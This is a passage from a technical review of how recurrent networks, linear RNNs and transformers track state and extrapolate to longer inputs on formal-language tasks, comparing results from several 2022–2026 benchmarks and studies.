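An error matters once it is large compared with the distance between states. To measure this, Chung and colleagues run a trained network on many sequences, group its hidden states at step t by the true state, and average each group to get a centroid. R(t) is the average distance of a hidden state from its own centroid, and M(t) is the smallest distance between two centroids, both measured after the readout matrix. Their ratio is

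$$q(t) = \frac{R(t)}{M(t)}$$

A nearest-centroid decoder outputs the state whose centroid is closest. A point less than M/2 from its own centroid is more than M/2 from every other centroid, so the decoder classifies it correctly. The bound of 0.5 comes from this condition. Because R is an average, the decoder can misclassify some points when q is below 0.5 and can still classify many correctly when q is above 0.5.

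If each step adds a drift of size d in a constant direction, a state moves half the separation M in M/(2d) steps, or 2/0.02 = 100 steps in the example. The measured R reflects only drift that differs between sequences, because drift that all sequences share moves the centroids too.

Chung and colleagues trained networks on parity, counting modulo 6 and permutations of three objects, lengthening the sequences from 2 to 60 symbols when accuracy was high enough. They then recorded the longest test length, up to 1,000, at which accuracy was at least 90 per cent. The table gives the best of 81 runs with one layer and with two. A dash means no run completed training.

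| Model | Parity | Modulo 6 | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba, negative multipliers | 1000 / 1000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Mamba-3 (complex multipliers) | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1000 / 1000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct, two factors | 1000 / 1000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | 1000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1000 |
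| Simple RNN with tanh | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 |
| State-gated RNN | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 |

Only the networks in the last two rows have nonlinear updates. The token-gated RNN has a full matrix and a gate that depends only on the input symbol, so its update is still linear in the old state. The state-gated RNN's gate also depends on the old state. Both nonlinear networks reached 1,000 in all three repetitions of every setting. The token-gated RNN reached 1,000 on three objects in a lucky run, but its average over three seeds was 467.

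Parity is an easy test of error control because each 1 flips the sign of an error without enlarging it, and the two states are far apart. If k states are evenly spaced on a circle, the decoder tolerates an error of up to 180/k degrees, which is 90 degrees for parity but only 30 for counting modulo 6.

On the three-object task with one-layer models, the ratios for Mamba and Mamba-3 were above the bound of 0.5 from the start. Neither model had completed the training on this task, so their high ratios reflect a failure to learn it rather than drift. Mamba with negative multipliers, the token-gated RNN and Gated DeltaProduct did drift. Their ratios started below 0.5 and rose above it, and the models later lost accuracy. The ratios for the two nonlinear networks stayed below 0.5 throughout.

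Across 107 runs on three objects that crossed the bound, the crossing time correlated strongly with the longest length passed (r = 0.87, with both on logarithmic scales). Runs remained accurate after the crossing, and the median ratio of spread to separation at the last length passed was 0.97, so the trained readouts worked until the spread was about as large as the separation. The correlation was at least 0.87 for every threshold tried from 0.5 to 4.

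This is good evidence about what goes wrong, but it is of little use for forecasting. Finding the crossing requires running the network that far and knowing the true states, and with those one could measure accuracy directly. A forecast from short runs would need the drift rate d, which Chung and colleagues say they cannot recover from a trained model.

They also tested error correction directly, by adding a little noise to the hidden state at step 20 and measuring the difference from an undisturbed run. The tanh network shrank the difference to about five millionths of its original size, while Gated DeltaProduct shrank it to 0.44 of its original size. Mamba with negative multipliers reached 0.47 by step 100, but this was because its whole state decayed, which also shrinks the distances between states. The token-gated RNN had magnified the difference 400 billion times by step 500 but was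 still tracking the state, because the distances between its states had grown too.

ReLU and several other nonlinearities worked as well as tanh on three objects, but rescaling the whole state vector to a fixed length, which is also nonlinear, did not. Looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, have nonlinear updates and still fail on very long chains of steps. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) found that their repeated updates degraded the state and that the networks did not reliably repair it. Without repair, even a constant rate of one error per thousand steps leaves only 37 per cent of runs intact after a thousand steps. *PAR* (2026) addresses the drift in such models by resetting the size of the state after each loop and training every loop to output the correct intermediate state.

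### The added input term

Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, tested whether the added vector b in a linear RNN's update causes the failure, using small one-layer networks whose transition matrices are products of reflections. Each task had two input symbols, and the network had to give the position of one object after every symbol. Howe trained on 32 symbols and tested on 512, with and without b. The scores are median accuracies at the last position over five runs:

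| Task | Reflections per symbol | With b | Without b | b deleted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Counting modulo 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| S4 | 3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| A5 | 4 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| S5 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Every network in the table fitted the training length perfectly, but every network with b was at or near chance accuracy by position 512. Deleting b from the trained networks (last column) did not ruin accuracy at 32 symbols in any of the 49 tested, contrary to Howe's prediction. In 18 of the 20 networks for parity, S4, A5 and S5, deleting b restored tracking at 512 symbols without retraining, so the reflections had already learned the right automaton and b was causing the errors.

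Howe also started networks at an exact solution with b set to zero. Training made b grow, and accuracy on S5 at position 512 fell to 0.23. In Howe's interpretation, b grows because training rewards confident outputs and a longer state vector makes outputs more confident. Reflections cannot change the vector's length, so only b can increase it. The experiments do not isolate this cause.

The result has clear exceptions. Counting modulo 3 drifted even without b, and nobody has explained why. When Howe deleted b, parity networks with more reflections than they needed recovered in only one or two of five runs. The study used one kind of network and one optimiser, and its 202 runs took under an hour on one graphics card.

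S4 and A5 needed more reflections here than the two that were enough for Siems and colleagues. Howe attributes this to the form of the answer, because if a network stores S4 as the orientation of a cube, a linear readout cannot treat the two ends of a diagonal as the same object. The smallest network that solves a task thus depends on the form in which it must output the state.

Deleting b would not work in a language model, which needs the term to take in content. In the one-unit flip-flop described earlier, b writes the new value. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) describes how b can also renew decayed parts of the stored state when the input reveals part of the state, such as which object is in a given position.

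In *Symmetry in Time*, Shikder, Dey and colleagues (2026) show that a linear tracker without b can stay accurate on inputs much longer than those it was trained on. Each unit of their HyperSSM multiplies its state by a sign, a complex number or a quaternion (four numbers that can encode a rotation in three dimensions), and none of these changes the size of the state. They trained it on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols with only the final answer as a target. It scored 100 per cent on A5 and S5 at lengths up to 1,000, using a state of five numbers for S5. But they chose the kind of number to suit each task, so the networks started with the right sort of memory.

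HyperSSM is still linear in its state, so it cannot correct errors either, but its errors are very small. Shikder and colleagues prove that if the learned transitions are within ε of exact ones and the readout tolerates a displacement of r, the network is right on every string shorter than r/ε. With r = 0.2 and ε = 0.0001, that guarantees correct results on strings shorter than 2,000 symbols. Drift returns much sooner when the inputs are noisy. After two minutes of tracking a real gyroscope's orientation, a network of this kind was off by 26.5 degrees, compared with 30.9 degrees from adding up the sensor's readings directly.

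### One rule, or one solution per length

This error analysis does not apply to an ordinary transformer, which carries no state from step to step. In the same tests by Chung and colleagues, a transformer learned parity and counting modulo 6 at length 60 but failed at length 100. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because a transformer can learn a separate method for each length. A recurrent network has to apply the same update at every step, much as a proof by induction repeats one step, so what it learns from short sequences also works on long ones.

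They measured this by the amount of data needed. The task was addition modulo m, and for each setting they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. The test sequences had the same range of lengths as the training sequences, so the results do not depend on extrapolation. For parity, with lengths spread evenly from 2 to the maximum, the networks needed this many sequences:

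| Model | Training target | Max. 5 | Max. 10 | Max. 20 | Max. 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | final answer | 37 | 549 | – | – |
| Transformer | sum after every symbol | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM | final answer | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| LSTM | sum after every symbol | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A dash means that even the largest training set was not enough. When there is a target after every symbol, longer sequences contain more examples of the same update, so the LSTM needs fewer sequences, but the transformer needs far more.

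The gap between the transformer and the LSTM widens as the number of states grows. With a maximum length of 20 and a target after every symbol, the transformer needed 2,000 sequences for modulus 2, 66,800 for modulus 3 and 2 million for modulus 5, while the LSTM needed 2, 6 and 80. When the transformer instead wrote out all the partial sums after reading the input, it needed only 1,700 sequences for modulus 5. The recurrent networks did badly with this format because they had to recall the whole input from a state of fixed size.

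To see whether learning at one length helps at another, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared a single model trained on all lengths with separate models trained on one length each:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{total data for the separate models}}{\text{data for the single model}}$$

A κ above 1 means that one model trained on all the lengths needs less data than a separate model for each length. For addition modulo 5 at lengths up to 10, LSTMs had a κ well above 1 when trained on the final answer or on a sum after every symbol. Transformers had a κ of about 1 or below in every format. When they wrote out the partial sums, κ was 0.28, so one model for all nine lengths needed about three and a half times as much data as nine separate models. The networks with a high κ were also the ones that worked at twice the training length, and the pattern was the same for S5.

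The study covers more than 200,000 training runs, but the networks are small (the main transformer has six layers) and the tasks are artificial. Its longest extrapolation test uses only 60 symbols, so a high κ is no evidence that a network will remain accurate over thousands of symbols.

### Tracking a class of states

A network may also fail on long inputs because it never tracked the full state. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters to compose the 12 even permutations of four objects, on sequences of 100. The 12 permutations fall into three classes of four. From position 17 on, the network's output was in the right class 99.96 per cent of the time but was the right permutation only 24.98 per cent of the time, about what guessing within the class would give.

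The classes are cosets, the sets formed by multiplying every element of a subgroup by the same permutation. The class works as a counter modulo 3 to which each permutation adds 0, 1 or 2, so a transformer can find the class by counting symbols, as it can with the fan's presses. Reordering the sequence can only multiply the product by the identity or one of the three double swaps, and the four possible results are the four members of its class.

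Zhang and Li prove that if all permutations are equally likely at each step, a model that uses only how often each one occurs cannot have a long-run accuracy above one divided by the class size. Their transformers came close to this limit on several groups. For S4, the classes have 12 members, and when a network identified the right class, it also identified the right permutation 8.3 per cent of the time. For A5, all 60 elements form a single class, and the transformers did no better than guessing. The transformers tracked the full state over the first few symbols, but training for much longer barely extended this stretch. After five million updates, a transformer on S4 was reliable for only nine symbols.

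LSTMs and GRUs (a similar gated network) also went through partial stages, but of a different kind. On A5, all six of these networks in the main comparison went through a stage where they got about one answer in three right, because they were tracking the positions of two of the five objects, which leaves three possible even permutations. All six then reached nearly perfect tracking, though one LSTM later lost it.

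The positions of two objects are easy to update one symbol at a time but of little use for combining two halves of a sequence, because the second half may move the objects from boxes that its summary does not cover. A counter modulo 3 works either way, since the totals for the two halves can be added. Zhang and Li found no classes of the two-object kind in standard transformers, which fits the idea that transformers combine stretches of the sequence in parallel. They do not claim that the architecture rules such classes out, and a transformer with added recurrence had one.

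These networks are small, most settings had three runs, and the results depend on how the networks were trained. At a higher learning rate, the GRUs on A5 stayed below 4 per cent accuracy and showed no such stage. Zhang and Li added the lower rate after seeing this result.

They also checked that the recurrent networks use the classes internally. There are 20 ways to place two objects in five boxes. In four of the six networks, the average hidden states for these 20 classes lay close to the corners of a regular dodecahedron in three dimensions of the state. Replacing those three components with the ones from another sequence made the network continue from that sequence's class. The other two networks needed seven dimensions. Across all six networks, at least 90 per cent of predictions over the next 50 positions followed the other sequence's class.

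## Four small tasks and their successors

Most of the experiments described so far test one language at a time, chosen to bring out a particular strength or weakness. A benchmark puts several tasks together so that researchers can compare architectures on the same terms. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, published one that many later papers on state tracking reuse. It has 15 tasks, of which a finite automaton can solve four:

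| Task | Example | What to remember | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | aaabba has two b's: even | odd or even so far | 2 |
| Even pairs | aabba contains ab once and ba once: even | first and latest symbol | 5 |
| Cycle navigation | forward, forward, stay, back, forward: position 2 | position on a ring of five | 5 |
| Modular arithmetic | 1 + 2 − 4 = 4 (modulo 5) | value so far, and the operator waiting for its number | at most 20 |

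(The paper puts even pairs at two states and modular arithmetic at five, which leaves no room for the latest symbol or the waiting operator.)

Even pairs, despite its name, can be solved without counting. Each ab or ba is a change of letter, and after an even number of changes the string is back at the letter it started with. The answer is therefore "even" exactly when the first and last symbols are the same, which makes the task aperiodic. The other three tasks require counting modulo 2 or modulo 5 and belong to the soluble level. None of the four is at the hardest level, so a model could solve them all and still fail to compose permutations of five objects.

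The modular arithmetic task has two versions. In one, the machine works from left to right, so 2 − 3 − 3 × 2 comes to 2 modulo 5. In the other, multiplication comes first, as in the example from Grazzi and colleagues, and the answer is 3. Both versions are regular, but the second needs more memory because the machine has to store an unfinished product separately from the sum so far.

### The results of 2022

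Delétang and colleagues trained on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and reported the best result, because they wanted to know whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all. An appendix gives the means. In this table the best score comes first and the mean second, in per cent:

| Task | Guessing | Simple RNN | LSTM | Transformer |
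|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 | 100 / 95.5 | 100 / 100 | 52.0 / 50.4 |
| Even pairs | 50 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96.4 / 67.7 |
| Cycle navigation | 20 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 90.0 | 61.9 / 33.9 |
| Modular arithmetic | 20 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 24.2 / 23.1 |

They counted a task as solved at 90 per cent. The transformer's best run on even pairs reaches that threshold, but its mean across runs does not.

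The transformer's 61.9 per cent on cycle navigation came from a method that works less well on longer strings. Delétang and colleagues found from the attention weights that the first layer measured the share of forward and backward moves instead of their number, like the transformer in the fan example. The network's activations formed five clear clusters on strings of 20 symbols, one for each position on the ring, but these clusters merged on longer strings.

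Most later papers, including those by Grazzi and colleagues and by Santoni, train on strings of length 3 to 40 and test on lengths 40 to 256. The longest test string is about 6 times as long as the longest training string, rather than 12 times as in the original protocol, so scores from the two protocols are not comparable.

### What an average over four tasks hides

*Structured Linear CDEs* (Walker, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 models using the newer protocol. The paper's own models are linear RNNs whose transition matrices are between diagonal and full. One kind has small full blocks along the diagonal, and another is diagonal except for a single larger block. The scores are means over five runs. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the average across tasks after rescaling each one so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 100.

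| Model | Cycle navigation | Even pairs | Modular arithmetic | Parity | Average | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100 | 100 |
| xLSTM[1:1] | 56.6 | 100.0 | 34.4 | 100.0 | 72.8 | 65.9 |
| Diagonal with one block of 16 | 77.3 | 81.4 | 94.5 | 81.0 | 83.6 | 72.4 |
| Blocks of 4 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 45.6 | 88.4 | 81.3 | 72.9 |
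| Gated DeltaProduct | 61.4 | 99.6 | 58.0 | 98.8 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Transformer | 24.4 | 90.4 | 23.6 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 23.8 |

xLSTM[1:1] combines layers with a nonlinear recurrence and layers that train in parallel. Its average of 72.8 suggests a model that gets about three answers in four right. There is no task on which it does that. It solves even pairs and parity perfectly in every run, and it fails on the two tasks that need a ring of five values. Over a third of the 72.8 is also not an achievement, since guessing already earns 35.

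Among the models that train in parallel, the one with the best average, 83.6, solves none of the four tasks perfectly. Its lead also depends on whether the scores are adjusted for guessing. Ten points on parity are a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score, but ten points on cycle navigation are only an eighth. Rescaling the scores to correct for this reverses the order of the three best parallel models. Neither order is very reliable, because the gaps are small compared with the differences between runs (Gated DeltaProduct's score on modular arithmetic has a standard deviation of 20 points).

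Walker and colleagues also chose the width of each existing model separately for each task, using the same accuracy that the table reports. The four scores in a table row may therefore come from networks of different sizes, and the average at the end of the row may not be the average of any single network.

### Twenty-one tasks

*Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, May 2026) extended the four tasks to 21. It added six languages of brackets nested to a limited depth, between 2 and 12, and five of the Tomita languages, which are small binary languages from 1982. The remaining six are new "prefix languages", in which the first few symbols determine the answer and the rest are distractions. In the simplest, the model only has to report which of two symbols came first.

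Pert and colleagues' model uses the pairing trick that lets linear RNNs train in parallel, but replaces the matrix product with a small nonlinear network. It applies the same network in every round until one vector is left. The result matches reading from left to right only if the combining operation is associative, meaning that (xy)z = x(yz). Matrix multiplication is always associative, but a learned network may not be, so they initialise the network as a gated sum, which pushes it towards associativity without guaranteeing it.

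All models were trained on strings of 1 to 40 symbols, with three seeds each. In the table below, the first number is accuracy at those lengths and the second is accuracy at lengths 41 to 500. SD-SSM is Terzić and colleagues' model, which chooses among stored matrices. ALiBi encodes position by reducing attention to distant symbols.

| Task | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet | SD-SSM | Transformer (ALiBi) | Log-depth unit |
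|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 / 100 | 100 / 53.4 | 100 / 71.4 | 51.9 / 49.9 | 100 / 100 |
| Even pairs | 100 / 100 | 100 / 52.2 | 100 / 65.7 | 100 / 61.1 | 100 / 100 |
| Cycle navigation | 100 / 60.3 | 99.3 / 25.8 | 100 / 44.2 | 84.7 / 21.6 | 100 / 100 |
| Modular arithmetic | 100 / 100 | 85.4 / 76.5 | 100 / 99.9 | 86.3 / 54.4 | 100 / 100 |
| Which of two symbols came first | 100 / 100 | 98.8 / 52.4 | 100 / 61.8 | 99.9 / 56.0 | 100 / 100 |
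| Brackets to depth 12 | 100 / 82.1 | 96.7 / 74.6 | 100 / 72.9 | 99.6 / 84.4 | 100 / 96.0 |

Gated DeltaNet and the transformer both score poorly on long parity strings, at 53.4 and 49.9 per cent. The transformer did not learn parity even at the training lengths, while Gated DeltaNet learned it perfectly up to 40 symbols but failed on longer strings. The Gated DeltaNet in this test had negative eigenvalues, so it could express a solution.

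The log-depth unit reached 100 per cent on long inputs in 18 of the 21 tasks. The exceptions were brackets to depth 6, 8 and 12, at 98.5, 98.1 and 96.0 per cent. Pert and colleagues suggest that short strings contain too few examples, because the network has to learn the product of every pair of monoid elements. When they counted these pairs for depth 6, many were rare in strings of up to 40 symbols but common in long ones. Training on longer strings closed the gap. A maximum of 60 symbols was enough for depth 6, and with a maximum of 100, depths 8 and 12 reached at least 99.9 per cent.

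They also tried simpler ways of combining two vectors. Adding them was enough for parity and cycle navigation, where the order of the symbols doesn't matter. The same network scored 51.9 per cent on even pairs, because a sum doesn't preserve which symbol came first. Only the full version was perfect on modular arithmetic.

So far the log-depth unit produces one output for a whole string, and its designers leave next-token prediction to future work. On ListOps, a non-regular task with nested operations, two other tree-shaped networks had higher average accuracy than the log-depth unit.

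Even in a larger collection of tasks, the average score depends on which tasks are included. Over all 21 tasks, the LSTM averages 96.4 per cent on long inputs and the simple RNN 92.9. Without the six prefix languages, the RNN is ahead, with 97.4 against 95.2. The RNN tends to lose information about the beginning of a long string, and including six tests of this one weakness puts the LSTM first.

### Recognising a language or computing a function

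Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, raise a different objection to the original benchmark. Formal language theory is about recognisers, which accept or reject a string. Delétang and colleagues trained networks to turn one string into another, for example by reversing it, and then drew conclusions about the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies languages. Butoi and colleagues argue that such experiments are evidence about a hierarchy of functions, which is less well understood.

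The objection matters least for the regular tasks. Parity and even pairs are already yes-or-no questions, and an automaton that outputs a position on a ring needs the same states as one that accepts or rejects. Delétang and colleagues had also given a practical reason for their choice, which is that there is no general method for producing a sufficient set of strings outside a language.

Butoi and colleagues propose such a recipe and use it to build FLaRe, a benchmark of 18 languages, seven of them regular. For a string in a regular language, they start from its automaton without dead ends and give equal probability to everything it can do in a state q, which is to read one of the possible symbols or, if q is accepting, to stop. They then pick a length at random from those that occur in the language. To hit that length exactly, the sampler needs the probability $Z_i(q)$ that a walk from q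 stops after exactly i more symbols:

$$Z_0(q)=p(\text{stop}\mid q),\qquad Z_i(q)=\sum_a p(a\mid q)\,Z_{i-1}(qa)$$

where qa is the state after reading a. With i symbols to go, it chooses a with probability $p(a\mid q)\,Z_{i-1}(qa)/Z_i(q)$. For the language of repeated 01s, $Z_i$ is 0 at the start state for every odd i, so the sampler never attempts an odd length.

Half of all strings are negative examples, and these come from two sources in equal parts. One is random strings, which are often too easy. A network that checks only whether the first ten symbols alternate correctly would reject all but one in 1,024 random strings of the right length, and would still know nothing about the rest of the string. The other source is therefore near misses: the sampler takes a string in the language and inserts, deletes or replaces a few symbols, usually very few. If a proposed string turns out to be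 in the language after all, the sampler tries again. This becomes impractical for languages that contain nearly every string. (MLRegTest, a much larger collection, gets round the problem by building an automaton for the strings outside the language.)

The training set has 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, and the test strings have up to 500. Butoi and colleagues ran everything with two validation sets, which control the learning rate, the moment when training stops and the choice of model. The short one has strings of up to 40 symbols, so it contains no information about longer inputs, and the result shows how a network extrapolates by default. The long one goes up to 80, which favours networks that extrapolate well and so tests whether training can reach a general solution at all. For the regular languages, this table gives the mean of ten runs with the short set, then the best of 40 runs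 with the long set, in per cent:

| Language | Transformer | Simple RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 56 / 60 | 71 / 100 | 90 / 100 |
| Even pairs | 99 / 100 | 60 / 100 | 83 / 100 |
| Cycle navigation | 84 / 93 | 93 / 93 | 90 / 93 |
| Modular arithmetic | 69 / 88 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 100 |
| Repeated 01 | 72 / 86 | 97 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Starts with 1 | 98 / 100 | 80 / 100 | 94 / 100 |
| Two kinds of bracket, depth 3 | 70 / 82 | 95 / 100 | 91 / 98 |

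Majority (more 1s than 0s) was the only one of the 11 non-regular languages that any network solved perfectly. The transformer did worse than the recurrent networks on most languages. On repeated 01s and brackets, it had most trouble with strings one or two edits away from the language. Extra training targets, such as predicting which symbols can come next, helped in some cases and hurt in others.

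In FLaRe's version of cycle navigation, the string contains the answer, as in `>>=<>2`, and the network judges whether the whole string is correct. All three architectures peak at 93 per cent and have trouble with strings that have the right form but the wrong final digit. This shared ceiling would be expected if the networks check the form and ignore the moves. If so, 93 per cent on this version is weaker evidence of state tracking than 62 per cent on the original, where the network had to name the position itself.

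### The same architecture with different scores

The best score rises with the number of training runs. If one run in ten finds a general solution, the best of 3 runs will be a success 27 per cent of the time, the best of 10 runs 65 per cent, and the best of 40 runs over 98 per cent. Delétang and colleagues also varied the learning rate and, for transformers, the position information, so each transformer score is the best of 150 runs and each LSTM score the best of 30. Failure in all 150 runs, as on parity, is strong evidence that this kind of training does not find a solution, but a successful best run is little evidence that another run would succeed.

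For that question the mean is better, but one bad run can distort it. In a side experiment on modular arithmetic, Pert and colleagues trained their model ten times with a different optimiser and without dropout (randomly switching off units in training). Nine runs scored between 95.1 and 99.97 per cent and the tenth scored 40.2. The mean is 93.2, lower than any of the nine, while the median is 99.6. Their main comparison used three runs, which is too few to correct for such an outlier. The simple RNN averaged 65.4 per cent on one prefix language where the log-depth unit scored 100, yet the difference was not significant in the paper's own test.

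The choice of checkpoint can matter even more. Pert and colleagues scored every network at the end of training. Their Gated DeltaNet often generalised well earlier in training and then got worse, and they say that stopping early would probably have improved its results, including the 53.4 per cent on parity. Chung and colleagues, who reported the best of 81 runs, had a Gated DeltaNet that tracked parity over 1,000 symbols. Both results can be right, since Chung and colleagues measured what the architecture can reach and Pert and colleagues measured how it performed after a fixed training schedule.

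Differences in scoring sometimes explain only part of a disagreement. DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues got 97.7 per cent of modular arithmetic right in the best of three runs by Grazzi and colleagues, but averaged 63.9 per cent over five runs by Walker and colleagues, who used the same range of lengths. The standard deviation of those five runs was 7.2 points, so the best of them can't have been above 79 per cent. The rest of the gap must come from the training set-up, the network or the version of the task.

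Even pairs, the task that only compares two symbols, gives the clearest case. Three of these studies trained a simple RNN, an LSTM and a transformer on it, with strings of up to 40 symbols in training and up to 500 in testing. These are their mean scores:

| Study | Strings seen in training | Simple RNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delétang and colleagues | 128 million | 100 | 100 | 67.7 |
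| Pert and colleagues | 26 million | 77.4 | 100 | 61.1 or 91.5, depending on position information |
| Butoi and colleagues | 10,000, reused | 60 | 83 | 99 |

The simple RNN is perfect in the first study and the worst of the three in the last, while the transformer goes from last place to first. The amount of data may explain this, but the studies also differ in number of layers, use of dropout and training targets, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

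## MLRegTest: 1,800 languages sorted by logical complexity

Four tasks, or even 21, are too few to show which kinds of regular language are hard for a network to recognise. Van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2024) therefore put together 1,800 languages in 16 classes for *MLRegTest*. They designed the languages by hand because most of the automata they generated at random fell into one of the simplest classes.

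### Sixteen classes

A language in MLRegTest is the set of strings that meet some condition about short patterns. Its class depends partly on what counts as an occurrence of a pattern. For the pattern aa, the two a's may have to stand side by side. They may only have to stand side by side after we delete every symbol outside a chosen set, called the tier. Or one a may come anywhere after the other. The class also depends on the logic that combines the patterns. The numbers in brackets are the numbers of languages:

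| Condition | Side by side | Side by side on a tier | Any distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the listed patterns occurs | strictly local (90) | tier strictly local (150) | strictly piecewise (90) |
| At least one of them occurs | complements of these (90) | complements of these (150) | complements of these (90) |
| Any use of "and", "or" and "not" | locally testable (90) | tier locally testable (150) | piecewise testable (90) |
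| First-order logic | locally threshold testable (180) | tier locally threshold testable (300) | star-free (30) |

The third row allows conditions such as "if aa occurs, ab occurs too". First-order logic can also refer to individual positions, so it can count occurrences up to a fixed limit ("aa occurs at least twice"). Two more classes use "and", "or" and "not" on patterns that mix adjacent symbols with symbols at any distance. One has 90 languages, and the other, which uses a tier, has 150.

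The remaining two classes need monadic second-order logic, which can also refer to sets of positions, such as every second a. This logic defines exactly the regular languages. One class has 30 languages defined only by a count modulo a prime. The other, called "regular", has 30 that combine such a count with a condition from another class.

Here are four conditions on the letter a, each from a different class, applied to the same strings. The tier consists of a and e.

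| String | Strictly local: no aa side by side | Tier strictly local: no aa on the tier | Strictly piecewise: no a after another a | Modular: even number of a's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baab | out | out | out | in |
| abca | in | out | out | in |
| abea | in | in | out | in |
| abce | in | in | in | out |

Deleting b and c from abca leaves aa, but in abea the e stays between the two a's. To recognise the strictly local language, a machine has to remember whether the previous symbol was an a. For the tier language, it has to remember whether an a or an e came last, which is a flip-flop that ignores b and c. The piecewise language needs only a write-once memory of whether an a has appeared, and the modular one needs a counter.

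The logical order differs from the algebraic one used so far. This language is strictly local, which puts it at the bottom of the logical order, but it already needs a memory that the machine can overwrite. MLRegTest also doesn't reach the hardest algebraic level. Combining a counter modulo a prime with a star-free condition always gives a soluble machine, so none of the 1,800 languages requires composing permutations of five objects.

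The classes overlap. For example, every strictly local language is also locally testable. A language therefore represents a class only if it belongs to none of the smaller or incomparable classes. Van der Poel and colleagues checked this for all 1,800 languages, using algorithms that decide membership from a language's smallest automaton or from that automaton's transition monoid. Each class has ten base patterns in alphabets of 4, 16 and 64 symbols, and most classes also vary the length of the patterns. The automata have between 2 and 613 states, with a median of 11.

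### Random strings and boundary pairs

The training set for each language has 100,000 strings, half of them in the language, with equally many of each length from 20 to 29. All members of a given length are equally likely to be drawn, and so are all non-members of that length. Subsets of 10,000 and 1,000 strings show the effect of less data.

Suppose a string must contain aa and the alphabet has 64 symbols. A sampler that picks evenly among the symbols still allowed at each step would rarely write aa by chance, so it would usually be forced to write it at the end. In about 98 per cent of 20-symbol strings, aa would fill the last two places, so a network could ignore everything before them. MLRegTest's sampler avoids this by weighting each symbol by the number of complete strings it can lead to.

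Each language also has four test sets of 100,000 strings, none of which occur in training. They cross two lengths (20 to 29 symbols, or 31 to 50) with two ways of choosing strings. The random sets resemble the training data. The boundary sets, which the paper calls adversarial, consist of pairs that differ by one inserted, deleted or replaced symbol, with one string of each pair in the language and the other outside it. A network that gives both strings the same answer gets exactly half of the pair right. (FLaRe's near misses are not paired in this way.)

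A model can score very well on the random sets without having learned the language. For example, suppose a language over four symbols forbids an a anywhere after another a, but the model rejects only strings with three or more a's. It then wrongly accepts strings with exactly two a's and is right on all others. A random string of 25 symbols has about six a's on average, and only 3.3 per cent of the non-members of length 20 to 29 have exactly two, so the model scores 98.4 per cent on the short random set. It scores 99.9 per cent on the long random set, because longer strings have even more a's. In every boundary pair, one string has one a and the other has two. The model accepts both, so it scores 50 per cent on these pairs.

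Training on random strings does little to correct such a rule. With 1,000 training strings, only about 16 would have exactly two a's.

### What the networks scored

Van der Poel and colleagues trained a simple RNN, an LSTM, a GRU and a two-layer transformer once on every language and every size of training set, 21,600 networks in all. These are the mean accuracies in per cent, where guessing gives 50:

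| Network | Short random | Long random | Short boundary | Long boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 94.8 | 85.0 | 71.4 | 66.2 |
| LSTM | 94.7 | 91.1 | 74.8 | 71.3 |
| GRU | 97.6 | 96.6 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Transformer | 96.1 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 69.0 |
| Overall | 94.4 | 88.8 | 78.1 | 73.4 |

(The overall figures are the paper's own and are not exact averages of the rows above them, probably because they weight the classes differently.)

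Accuracy falls by about 16 points from random strings to boundary pairs at either length, but by only about 5 from short to long strings. On short strings, the error rate rises from 5.6 per cent for random strings to 21.9 per cent for boundary pairs. At that error rate, networks may be giving the same answer to both strings in as many as 44 per cent of pairs.

The GRU shows most clearly why testing on longer strings is not enough. Its accuracy hardly changes with length, at least up to 50 symbols. Yet it gets about 15 per cent of boundary strings wrong at either length, though random strings alone would suggest that it had nearly solved the benchmark. In many languages, then, it has learned a stable rule that differs slightly from the right one.

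Modular counting is an exception, because longer strings lower accuracy more than boundary pairs do. This is expected for parity, where every string is on the boundary, so a random test is already a boundary test. Piecewise testable languages show the same pattern, but there is no such simple explanation for them.

The amount of training data also changes the ranking:

| Network | 1,000 strings | 10,000 strings | 100,000 strings |
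|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 73.6 | 79.6 | 83.9 |
| LSTM | 72.0 | 85.5 | 90.1 |
| GRU | 84.3 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| Transformer | 77.9 | 83.0 | 86.7 |

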